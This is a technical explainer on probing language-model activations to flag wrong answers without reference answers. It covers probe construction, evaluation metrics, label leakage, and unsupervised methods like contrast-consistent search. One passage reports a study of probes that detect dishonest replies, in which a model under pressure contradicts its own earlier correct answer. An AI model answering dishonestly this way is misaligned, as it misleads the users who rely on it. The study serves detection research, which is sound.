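# Detecting wrong answers in language models from their activations, without reference answers

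## What an activation readout is and where reference answers enter

An activation readout is a rule that takes numbers a language model computes internally while processing a text and turns them into a score or a label. Such a score can estimate how likely the model's answer is to be wrong. The most common readout is a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers fit to the internal numbers without changing the model. Probes attract attention because language models answer far more questions than anyone can check, and a finished probe needs no reference answer (an independently known correct answer) for the answer it scores. But almost every probe needed reference answers at an earlier stage, and overlooking this causes much of the confusion about the method.

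In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Kalai could see the mistake at once, but most people with a question like this would ask once, get a well-formed date with no sign of doubt, and have nothing to compare it with.

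That was in May 2025, and the newest models still make factual errors. *All evaluations*, Artificial Analysis' running collection of benchmark results, lists a top accuracy of 79% on a test of factual knowledge, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Asking a model how sure it is is of limited help in finding the errors. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports an audit in which models from six labs rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Of 167 wrong answers, 120 came with a rating above 80. That share drops to about half under the audit's provisional rescoring, so the exact figure is uncertain, but many confident errors remain under every scoring the audit tried.

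### Tokens, layers, activations and logits

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the vector, partly by adding information from earlier tokens. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation, or hidden state. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) studies two models that each have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. In either model, a 100-token answer produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers.

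The model uses the last layer's activation to compute a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means that token is more likely to come next. The model then outputs either the most probable token or one sampled according to the probabilities.

Suppose the only sensible answers are YES and NO. The output margin is then the logit for YES minus the logit for NO, and a model that always picks the likelier answer writes YES whenever the margin is above zero. The margin is itself a readout of the last activation, but it comes with the model and needs no fitting. It reduces thousands of numbers to one, and the written answer keeps only that number's sign. The case for probes depends on these reductions discarding information that is useful for detecting errors, which experiments have to show.

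### A probe worked by hand

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) uses about the simplest probe there is. In an example small enough to work by hand, each activation has two numbers instead of thousands. Someone has asked a model six questions, checked the answers, and recorded one activation for each question.

The three correct answers have activations (4, 5), (5, 4) and (6, 6), whose mean is (5, 5). The three wrong ones have (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 0), whose mean is (2, 1). The probe's direction, w, is the arrow from the wrong mean to the correct mean:

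w = (5, 5) − (2, 1) = (3, 4), with length ‖w‖ = √(3² + 4²) = 5

The midpoint between the two means is μ = (3.5, 3). To score a new activation h, subtract the midpoint, take the dot product with w (multiply the matching entries and add up), and divide by the length of w:

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

The model then answers a seventh question, for which no reference answer is available. The activation is (3, 2). Subtracting the midpoint leaves (−0.5, −1), the dot product is (−0.5 × 3) + (−1 × 4) = −5.5, and the score is −1.1. This puts the answer on the wrong-answer side of the midpoint, so a threshold of 0 flags it. An eighth answer, with activation (4, 3), scores 0.3 and passes, but a more cautious user could flag it too by setting the threshold at 0.5.

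The score is a distance along a direction, not a probability. Converting a score of −1.1 into a probability of error requires a further fit on answers already checked for correctness. Other linear probes, such as logistic regression, choose the direction differently but score new answers with the same kind of dot product.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, added an extra output to a model and trained it to predict P(IK), the probability that the model would answer a given question correctly. Their labels came from grading 30 sampled answers per question. They fine-tuned the whole model along with the new output, so this was not a probe on a fixed model. Azaria and Mitchell kept the model fixed and trained a small neural network on its activations for sentences from a set of 6,084, each labelled true or false. They tested the network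 on topics left out of its training data, where its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model.

### Measuring a score on ten answers

Suppose the toy probe scores ten more answers, and someone then checks all ten. Low scores are the suspicious ones.

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −2.6 | −1.9 | −1.1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
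| Checked | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong | correct | correct | wrong | correct | correct | correct |

AUROC measures the ranking as a whole, without using a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs, and the correct answer scores higher in all but four of them (C against D, and C, E and F against G). The AUROC is therefore 20/24, or 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

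Flagging does need a threshold. With the threshold at 0, the probe flags A, B, C and D. Error recall, the share of wrong answers that are flagged, is three out of four, or 75%. The false-positive rate, the share of correct answers that are flagged, is one out of six, or 17%. Lowering the threshold to −1.5 leaves only A and B flagged, which removes the false positive but reduces recall to 50%.

When errors are rare, a false-positive rate of 17% can make most flags false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the same recall and false-positive rate would flag 15 wrong answers and about 163 correct ones.

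A user may care more about the answers that got through. Of the six unflagged answers, one is wrong, so 17% of what goes out is in error. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, call this the residual risk and prove that it follows from quantities already on the table:

residual risk = error rate × (1 − error recall) / (1 − share flagged) = 0.4 × 0.25 / 0.6 = 0.17

They also show that AUROC amounts to error recall averaged over every possible review budget (the share of answers that someone can check). Two scores with the same AUROC can therefore have different error recall at the budget a user has.

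A model can rank valid conclusions above invalid ones and still answer no better than chance if its decision threshold is in the wrong place. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the conclusions did, but the model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Its output margin for YES over NO was always above zero, but it was usually larger for the valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.89. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single new threshold on logical structures different from those they tested, which raised accuracy to 81%. A linear probe on the hidden states ranked the conclusions even better, with an AUROC of 0.96, but most of the information was already in the logits.

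### Four points of entry for a reference answer

The probe scored the seventh toy answer using its activation, the midpoint and the direction w. It used no reference answer for the seventh question, so in that sense it is reference-free at use. Reference answers can still enter at four points: when someone labels the training data, decides which end of the direction means "wrong", validates the score, or scores a new answer. Claims that a method works "without reference answers" usually apply only to scoring new answers.

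Reference answers enter most obviously through the training labels. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) ask a model questions with known answers, compare each response with the known answer, and label it 1 if correct or 0 if wrong. They then train the probe on these labels. *No Answer Needed* also takes its labels from gold answers to trivia questions. The "answer" in its title is the model's own, because its probe reads the activation before the model has written anything.

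A label can also come from something weaker than a reference answer. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) describes two cybersecurity tasks. In the multiple-choice task, a response is wrong if it differs from the reference answer. In the open-ended task, the model has to recall the identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and a response counts as wrong if it contains an identifier that is not in a fixed knowledge base. This method doesn't require a reference answer for each question, but a genuine identifier attached to the wrong technique is labeled correct. A probe trained on such labels learns to detect fabricated identifiers, which are only one kind of wrong answer.

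The toy direction runs from wrong to correct because the labels showed which mean came from the wrong answers and which from the correct ones. A method that finds a direction without labels, such as an unsupervised search for a "truth direction", doesn't identify which end corresponds to wrong answers, so someone has to determine that separately. Getting it backwards changes the AUROC in the ten-answer example from 0.83 to 0.17.

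Evaluations can obscure their use of reference answers. When Orgad and colleagues tested their probes on datasets the probes had not been trained on, they reported the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, to allow for signals that reverse from one dataset to another. This is a fair test of whether any signal exists, but it uses reference answers to choose the signal's direction. A user with no checked answers from the new dataset would not know whether low or high scores indicate wrong answers.

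Choosing the threshold can also require human labels. Azaria and Mitchell tested their classifier on 245 sentences that the model itself had written. It rated about 70% of them true, while human judges rated just under half true. They then used 30% of the judged sentences to choose a better threshold. For the best layer, accuracy rose from 0.64 on the full set to 0.71 on the remaining sentences.

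Validation still requires checked answers. Without the bottom row of the ten-answer table, the scores remain, but AUROC, error recall and false-positive rate can't be calculated. Gulati and Wunder therefore treat a probe as an audit tool whose user first tests it on labelled outputs from the setting where it will be used, and tests it again after any change to the model, the data or the way the model generates answers. Someone who skips this can still sort answers by score, but won't know what share of the errors is at the bottom of the ranking.

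A probe should score a new answer without a reference answer, but preparing the input can introduce one. Orgad and colleagues read activations at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For open-ended questions, their code located these tokens by matching the gold label where possible and used a language model only when the match failed. Using the gold label matters little here, because language models picked out the answer without it 95% to 99% of the time in a trial on 1,000 questions.

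*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports a more serious leak in its own experiments. On school mathematics problems, the text that the probe read stopped at the final-answer line or at the first appearance of the reference number, whichever came first. The label depended on that same number, so the stopping point alone carried information about whether the answer was right.

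### Before the answer, before the user, before deployment

Writers on this subject use the word "before" for three different moments, and the differences matter for what a score can do.

A probe can read a model's activations before the model writes its answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use the activation at the last token of the question, and the P(IK) of Kadavath and colleagues is also computed from the question. The resulting score is a forecast of whether the model will answer correctly. It depends only on the question, so five answers sampled for one question all get the same score, even if two are right and three are wrong. The forecast can help someone decide whether to let the model answer.

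Checking an answer before a user sees it is a different task, because the score can depend on the answer itself. Kadavath and colleagues also did this by showing a model its own proposed answer and measuring P(True), the probability the model gave to the answer being true. In Gulati and Wunder's set-up, a model solves a problem and another pass judges the solution. The answers with the lowest scores go to a person or back for more computation, and the rest go to the user.

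A probe applied before the final-answer line may be checking an answer already stated in the reasoning rather than forecasting whether the answer will be correct. Earlier versions of Kirin's paper described a probe as "strictly pre-answer" because it read only the text before that line. Kirin later found that the correct conclusion already appeared in that text in 871 of 1,557 answers to logic questions (56%). A new test used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, from responses that had not yet stated an answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had written, so some forecasting was possible on that task.

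Testing before deployment assesses the model as a whole, whereas forecasting and checking each assess a single answer. A tester can use either kind of score. Testing differs because the tester chooses the prompts, and so can pick ones with known answers or pay someone to check the responses. After deployment, other people write the prompts, most of which come without known answers, and the same probe has to work on all of them.

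## Training a probe on answers that have been checked

A probe is trained on questions with known answers, and fitting it takes little computing time. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted a direction to 10,000 stored activations in under three minutes on a CPU. Their experiments also took about 160 GPU hours, mostly to run the models and collect activations. How well a probe works depends mainly on how its makers choose the questions, grade the answers and keep the test data separate.

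### From questions to a tested probe

The probe needs examples of both right and wrong answers, so the first step is to collect a set of questions that the model gets partly right and partly wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues picked datasets on which their models scored in the middle range. They avoided multiple choice, because a lucky guess would be labeled correct even though the model didn't know the answer. Their main source was 60,000 questions from TriviaQA, a public collection of trivia.

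The model then answers every question. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely next token, so each question yields one answer and one label. Other researchers sample several answers per question, which gives more data but makes it easier to contaminate the test.

A grader then checks each answer against its reference. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) counted a TriviaQA answer as correct if it matched the reference as a substring. Others ask a second language model to judge. Orgad and colleagues dropped refusals, while Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as wrong. They found that these responses lay further towards the wrong end of their direction than real mistakes did. Keeping refusals therefore adds easy cases to the test, which a user could spot by reading the answer.

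The next step is to record activations at one or more layers and token positions. This requires access to a model's internals, but the model need not be the one that wrote the answer. Mrykhin and Malykh fed answers from one model into another and probed the second. The largest model they tried, Qwen3 32B, was usually the best detector, regardless of which model had written the answers.

The researcher must then choose a layer and a position, using labelled answers that are kept out of the final test. Mrykhin and Malykh divided TriviaQA into 10,000 questions for training, 1,000 for choosing the layer and position, and 17,944 for testing. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 questions to pick a layer. The layers they picked ranged from 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B to 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Mrykhin and Malykh also found that the best layer was usually in the second half of the network,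 but its exact depth varied.

The researcher then fits the final probe and scores it on questions that were not used for fitting or for choosing the layer.

### Difference of means or logistic regression

The toy probe of the previous section used the difference of means, w = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the mean activation of the correct answers and μ₀ the mean of the wrong ones. It scored an activation h by how far h lies along w from the midpoint μ of the two means. Nothing here needs tuning. Logistic regression instead searches for the weights w and offset b that best predict the labels. It turns an activation into a probability of being correct,

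p(h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and picks w and b to minimise

−(1/N) Σ [ yᵢ log p(hᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(hᵢ)) ] + α‖w‖²

The sum runs over the N labelled answers, with yᵢ = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It grows when the probe gives a low probability to an answer's actual label. The last term penalises large weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), which uses this loss to train a probe for a different property, tunes α on separate development data.

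The penalty matters because each activation has 4,096 numbers and there are only a few hundred training answers. With so few answers, some flat boundary will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on the training answers is therefore not evidence that the probe can detect wrong answers.

Logistic regression does better than the difference of means when some entries of the activation vary a lot for reasons unrelated to correctness. Suppose an activation has two independent entries, each normally distributed and each higher by 2 on average for correct answers. The first has a standard deviation of 10 and the second a standard deviation of 1. The difference of means is (2, 2), which weights both entries equally, so the noise in the first obscures the signal in the second and the AUROC is about 0.61. The best weighting divides each difference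 by that entry's variance, giving (0.02, 2), and reaches an AUROC of 0.92. For correlated entries, the same correction is w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ is the covariance matrix within each group. Given enough data, logistic regression learns a similar weighting.

When activations have 4,096 entries, Σ has more than eight million distinct values, too many to estimate from fifty or a hundred answers. The difference of means is therefore the safer choice with few labels, and it is a good baseline in any case. Logistic regression is worth trying with thousands of labels and a separate set for tuning the penalty. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Correctness Is a Direction*, using identical activations from fifty questions, each with one correct answer and the wrong options from a multiple-choice test. The accuracies differed by at most 2.1 percentage points.

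More elaborate probes can do better with the same labels. Mrykhin and Malykh insert a few trainable vectors into the model's input and train them together with the linear probe, leaving the model itself unchanged. On TriviaQA with Qwen3 32B, this raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.868. Training takes more computing time, however, because every step has to run the whole model. In the most compute-intensive case, it took about 27 hours to reach the best validation result.

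### Reading at the end of the question

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues read activations at the last token of the question in six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model they fitted a direction on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to five other sets of questions, which covered the birth years of notable people, the countries of cities, simple sums, Olympic gold medal winners and school mathematics word problems (GSM8K). The AUROCs were as follows.

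| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B | DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | Mistral 7B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.804 | 0.826 | 0.758 | 0.735 | 0.796 | 0.734 |
| People | 0.722 | 0.708 | 0.800 | 0.825 | 0.760 | 0.680 |
| Cities | 0.732 | 0.880 | 0.842 | 0.879 | 0.880 | 0.840 |
| Sums | 0.858 | 0.835 | 0.837 | 0.847 | 0.782 | 0.844 |
| Medals | 0.680 | 0.770 | 0.586 | 0.638 | 0.645 | 0.670 |
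| GSM8K | 0.534 | 0.499 | 0.601 | 0.552 | 0.579 | 0.578 |

In the same study, a classifier given only a numerical summary of the question's text, and nothing from the model's internals, beat the direction on TriviaQA for five of the six models. Much of what predicts success on familiar questions is how hard each question is. But on questions about people, cities, sums and medals, the direction beat both that classifier and the model's stated confidence in 22 of 24 comparisons.

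The direction fitted on TriviaQA did not transfer to GSM8K, where a classifier based on it was close to guessing, with 50% accuracy. Activations do carry some information about success in mathematics, since a classifier based on a direction fitted on GSM8K itself reached 65% to 67%, though that is still weak.

Reading the probe at the end of the question probably contributes to the weakness, because a long calculation can go wrong in steps the model has not yet taken. Mrykhin and Malykh trained linear probes on GSM8K and read them near the end of the written solution, where the probes reached AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.82. The two studies used different models and prompts, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of position.

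### Reading at the answer itself

Most early probes for generated text read the last token of the response. In 2024, Orgad and colleagues showed that this is often the wrong place, because the model may carry on writing after it has given the answer. They read the exact answer tokens instead, which they defined as those whose alteration would change whether the answer is correct. They tested four models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on ten datasets. For two of the models, linear probes gave these AUROCs:

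| Token read | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, mathematics | Llama 3, TriviaQA | Llama 3, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last token of response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Reading the probe at the answer instead of the last token yields a gain of 0.02 to 0.18. Across the whole response, the signal was strong just after the question, faded as the model wrote, peaked at the answer and rose again somewhat at the end. Output scores also improved when read at the answer. Taking the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens, rather than in the whole response, raised the AUROC for Mistral on TriviaQA from 0.63 to 0.75. A probe read at the answer should therefore be compared with output scores read there too, or part of its apparent lead will come from the position alone.

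These were small models writing fairly short answers. The method also has to find the answer in each response, and some responses, such as an essay, a plan or a long proof, have no short answer.

### Reading just after the answer

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, avoid the search by showing the model its own answer again, followed by a line break. The activation at the line break can depend on the whole question and answer, but not on anything later. They then ask the model whether the answer is correct, Y or N, and afterwards ask it for a second answer.

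The main model, Gemma 3 27B, answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions and got 75.5% right. A logistic-regression probe reading layer 30 of 62 at the line break predicted whether the model would go on to answer Y or N, with an AUROC of 0.986. The best combination of other signals, including the model's stated confidence and its token probabilities, reached 0.908. On wrong answers alone, the probe scored 0.958 and the combination scored 0.715.

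The 0.986 measures how well the probe predicts the model's verdict on its own answer, not how well it finds wrong answers. Gemma's verdict was Y (correct) for 98% of its correct answers, but also for 68% of its wrong ones. A probe that reproduced every verdict would therefore detect only 32% of the wrong answers. The model supplies these labels, so they require no reference answers, but they train the probe to label the model's undetected errors as correct.

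Another of the study's tests does use reference answers. In 856 cases, Gemma gave a new answer after a wrong first one, and the researchers tested whether the line-break activation could predict if the new answer was right. The AUROC was 0.614, compared with 0.475 for the other signals combined. For a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, it was 0.774 compared with 0.568. So the line-break activation carries some information about correctness that the model's outputs do not, although for Gemma the amount is modest.

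Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the information the probe reads. They scrambled the answer in the prompt, which left the model almost unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and then restored the original activation at a single position and layer. Restoring the activation at the line break in layer 30 recovered about 74% of the lost ability. Restoring it at either of two later positions recovered none, although probes could also predict the verdict from those positions. A probe can therefore read information that the model does not go on to use. This is not a problem for flagging errors, but it limits what a successful probe reveals about how the model works.

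### Comparing the start and end of the reasoning

Reasoning models write a long working-out, marked off from the final response, before they answer. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, first released as *CLUE* (2025), record the activations at every layer at the start and at the end of this working-out and subtract one from the other:

Δh = h(end) − h(start)

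The subtraction is meant to remove what the prompt contributed and leave the change that the reasoning produced. The method averages Δh over solutions known to be correct to get one centroid, and over wrong solutions to get another. To check a new solution, it measures the straight-line distance from the solution's Δh to each centroid at each layer, averages the distances over layers, and labels the solution correct or wrong according to which centroid is nearer.

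This is a close relative of the difference of means. For a single layer and squared distances,

‖h − μ₀‖² − ‖h − μ₁‖² = 2(h − μ) · (μ₁ − μ₀)

so choosing the nearer centroid is the same as asking on which side of the midpoint the activation falls. The seventh toy answer, at (3, 2), has a squared distance of 2 from the wrong mean and 13 from the correct one. The difference is −11, twice the dot product of −5.5 worked out earlier. Averaging unsquared distances over many layers breaks the exact equivalence but keeps the idea.

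Liang and colleagues call the method training-free, which is accurate in that it involves no optimisation, but it still needs labels. They computed the centroids from 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions to competition mathematics problems. A rule-based checker graded all the solutions against known answers.

They tested the method on the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, an American mathematics competition. On the 2024 paper, it correctly classified 80.9% of solutions by a 1.5-billion-parameter model. This is much better than calling every solution wrong, which would have scored 55% because the model was right 45% of the time. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the method's accuracy was 81.1%, only slightly better than the 79.2% it would have scored by approving every solution. The method caught 87% of the smaller model's wrong solutions but only 51% of the larger model's.

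The results were weaker outside mathematics. Liang and colleagues built new centroids for questions from physics, law, finance and the humanities, and accuracy was about 60% for both models. The smaller model's test set appears to have contained 1,263 answers in one class and 2,737 in the other. If so, always predicting the larger class would have been 68% accurate.

The method works better for choosing among many attempts at one problem. With 64 solutions per problem from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a plain majority vote got 17 of the 30 competition problems from 2024 right (56.7%). A vote among the 16 solutions nearest the correct centroid got 21 right (70.0%).

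### How many checked answers are enough

The trivia direction of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues worked well with only 160 labelled answers, and with 2,560 it performed as well as it did with the full training set of 48,540. Larger models needed fewer labels. Simple sums needed the most, perhaps because arithmetic goes wrong in many different ways.

A short calculation explains why such curves flatten. Let V be the total variance of the activations around their group mean, summed over all entries, and let n₁ and n₀ be the numbers of correct and wrong answers. The expected squared error in the estimated difference of means is

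V (1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

Quadrupling the number of labels halves the typical error, so going from 160 to 2,560 labels cuts it to a quarter. Once the error is small compared with the true distance between the means, adding more labels barely changes the direction.

Armstrong and colleagues report that fifty labelled questions are enough to train a probe, and that a hundred gave no improvement for the models they tabulated. Each question came with its wrong options, so the fifty questions supplied about 200 labelled answers. Choosing the layer took more labelled questions, a fifth of the held-out data. The wrong answers were options supplied by a test-writer, not mistakes the model had made. When the researchers used the probe's direction to pick the best of five answers the model had generated for each TriviaQA question, accuracy fell from 36.0% to 35.3%. Picking a correct answer whenever there was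 one would have given 46.7%. They attribute the result to the difference in format between short test options and freely written answers, which is plausible but not yet tested. The paper now has a more sceptical title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) used the smallest numbers of positive examples, in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They trained probes on one to ten examples of the thing to be detected, plus hundreds or thousands of ordinary examples. The probes had to detect either spam emails or dishonest replies, in which a model under pressure contradicts what it said when asked neutrally. With so few positive examples, using all the available negative ones worked better than using equal numbers of both. For the five best probes, it raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on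 dishonesty.

By the formula above, five positive and five negative examples give a squared error of 0.4V. Increasing the number of negative examples to 1,750 reduces the error to 0.2V, but adding more cannot reduce it below that.

The study gives little reason to think the result carries over to wrong answers. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only cases in which the model knew the right answer, because they wanted to detect dishonesty, not ignorance. When a model contradicts an answer it has just given correctly, its activations may well contain traces of both answers, whereas a model that never learned someone's birthday has no right answer to contradict. Wrong answers also have many causes, and five examples could easily miss most of them. The advice on sampling is most likely to transfer. If a model is right 95% of the time, a tester who grades 1,000 answers gets about 50 wrong ones, and should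 keep all 950 correct ones in the training set instead of discarding 900 to balance the groups. However, none of these studies tested this on ordinary errors, and in the spam task the benefit did not clearly persist after a switch from emails to text messages.

Testing can need more wrong answers than training does. Kirin's early forecast from 48 tokens used 412 answers, of which 45 were wrong. When Kirin relabelled each answer by the first conclusion it stated, adding activations to surface features raised the AUROC by 0.254, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.105 to 0.407. A test with so few wrong answers can hardly distinguish a true gain of 0.1 from one of 0.4, and that difference would matter a lot to a user. Someone with 200 checked answers may do better to fit a simple probe on some of them and save most of the wrong ones for the test.

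### Mistakes that inflate or blur the score

The most damaging mistake is to let the same question into both the training and the test set. This happens easily when researchers sample several answers per question and shuffle the answers before splitting them. Suppose a model solves half its problems on every attempt and fails the other half on every attempt. A probe that only recognises each problem could then reach an AUROC of 1.0 and be useless on new problems. Splitting the data by question prevents this. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) split 35,854 mathematics problems this way, with at least four attempts at each. Its probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 for models of both 4 and 8 billion parameters, just 0.03 to 0.04 above a classifier that used only features of the written text.

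If a probe's score drops sharply after the data are split by question, the probe was relying on recognising questions from its training set. Another check is to compare right and wrong answers to the same question, as Kirin did, because a probe cannot tell them apart by recognising the question. Reworded duplicates are harder to catch. Subhnil and colleagues searched their problem set for exact matches with several well-known benchmarks and found none, but they note that this search misses paraphrases.

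Choosing the layer on the test data is a subtler error. On a test of 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, a worthless readout has an AUROC of 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The best of 32 worthless, independent readouts will score about 0.62. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but trying several token positions at each layer increases it. With 5,000 answers of each kind, the best of the 32 would score only about 0.51.

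Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared the layer chosen on TriviaQA with the layer that worked best for each of the other datasets. Using the best layer for each dataset raised the AUROC by about 0.05 on average over cities, sums, medals and GSM8K. For Llama 3.3 70B on sums, the AUROC rose from 0.835 to 0.979. The test sets have thousands of questions, so luck explains little of a jump that large, and a middle layer may really be better for arithmetic. But a user who has no sums with checked answers cannot know that and will get 0.835, so reported results should come from the layer that the user would have picked.

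Grading errors usually make a probe look worse than it is. Let a be the share of answers marked correct that are really wrong, and b the share of answers marked wrong that are really correct. If these slips are unrelated to the activations, the difference of means shrinks by the factor 1 − a − b but keeps its direction, so training suffers little. The test suffers more:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

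With a = 5% and b = 15%, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.90 appears to have one of 0.82.

Grading errors on this scale do occur. When Kumaran and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grading with exact string matching, the two agreed on 93.2% of the short first answers but only 83.8% of the longer second ones. Subhnil and colleagues found that their grader had rejected correct answers of "true" where the reference answer was "yes". It had also marked as wrong nearly 3,000 attempts per model that it could not parse. Correcting the yes-or-no labels and similar cases changed the AUROC by only 0.004 at most.

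Grading mistakes that follow a pattern are worse than random ones. If a grader tends to reject long answers, the probe can learn to detect length. When the test answers are graded the same way, this raises the AUROC instead of lowering it, so the problem can't be detected from the score. A person has to read a sample of the graded answers, starting with those where the probe and the grader disagree most and including some where they agree.

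## Readouts that use few or no checked answers

Supervised training needs someone to mark answers right or wrong. Several methods instead use the rules of logic, the geometry of unlabelled activations, the contrast between answer options, a set of trusted examples, or the judgments of automatic graders. Most still use some checked answers, often to choose a layer or to decide which end of a direction corresponds to wrong answers.

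### Logical consistency

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be correct answers to a clear yes-or-no question. CCS turns each question into a contrast pair, so "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both statements.

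The most obvious difference between the two activations is the last word. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average activation of all the Yes statements from each Yes statement, and does the same for the No statements. It then fits a linear probe, p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b), where φ(x) is the normalised activation and p(x) is the probability that statement x is true. Write p⁺ for the probability of the Yes statement and p⁻ for that of the No statement. The loss for each question has two terms and no label:

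consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything would meet this condition, so the confidence term penalises the smaller of the two probabilities. CCS minimises the sum of the two terms, averaged over all questions. To answer a new question, it averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and checks whether the result is above 0.5.

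Suppose the probe gives the Yes statement about cats 0.9 and the No statement 0.1. The consistency term is 0 and the confidence term is 0.01. A probe with "true" and "false" swapped gives 0.1 and 0.9, and its two terms are again 0 and 0.01. In general, replacing each p with 1 − p leaves the consistency term unchanged:

[(1 − p⁺) − (1 − (1 − p⁻))]² = [1 − p⁺ − p⁻]² = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

If the two probabilities add up to 1, the swap only exchanges them. The smaller one keeps its value, so the confidence term doesn't change either. The swapped probe is also as easy to find, because reversing the signs of θ and b turns every p into 1 − p. Minimizing the loss can therefore separate statements into two groups, but it can't show which group is true. This is the sign problem, and solving it requires information from outside the loss.

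Burns and colleagues scored each test set under both labelings and kept the higher accuracy. This inflates the results very little. On 400 test questions, random guessing would score about 52% instead of 50%. But a user has to pick one labeling. If a direction sorts 70% of questions correctly, a majority vote over 21 checked answers picks the right labeling about 97% of the time. This falls to about 68% if the direction sorts only 55% correctly.

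Burns and colleagues also describe a way to tell which group is "true" without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one is true and the other false, so the statement "both are true" must be false. The group that this combined statement falls into is therefore the false one. They say this is possible in principle for a model that handles conjunctions well. It also works only if the groups really are "true" and "false".

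The tests of CCS covered ten datasets and six models. The averages exclude one model because its training data included most of the datasets. Average accuracy was 71.2% for CCS, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after an adjustment that balanced the two labels, and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. In another test, a prefix of absurd answers reduced the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations evidently kept information that the answers had lost. It is less clear why the answers got worse, because a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect.

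A few labels can fix the sign of the direction, but they can't make it track truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can achieve zero loss by encoding any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, let h be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the others, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The theorem doesn't show that a linear probe could express this property or that training would find it. The property that training finds depends on which features are prominent in the activations.

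Farquhar and colleagues then tested which features CCS finds. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, contrast pairs in which one prompt called a film review positive and the other called it negative. With ordinary prompts, CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods classified the reviews well. They then added "Banana" to the prompts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and a substantial number of CCS runs sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

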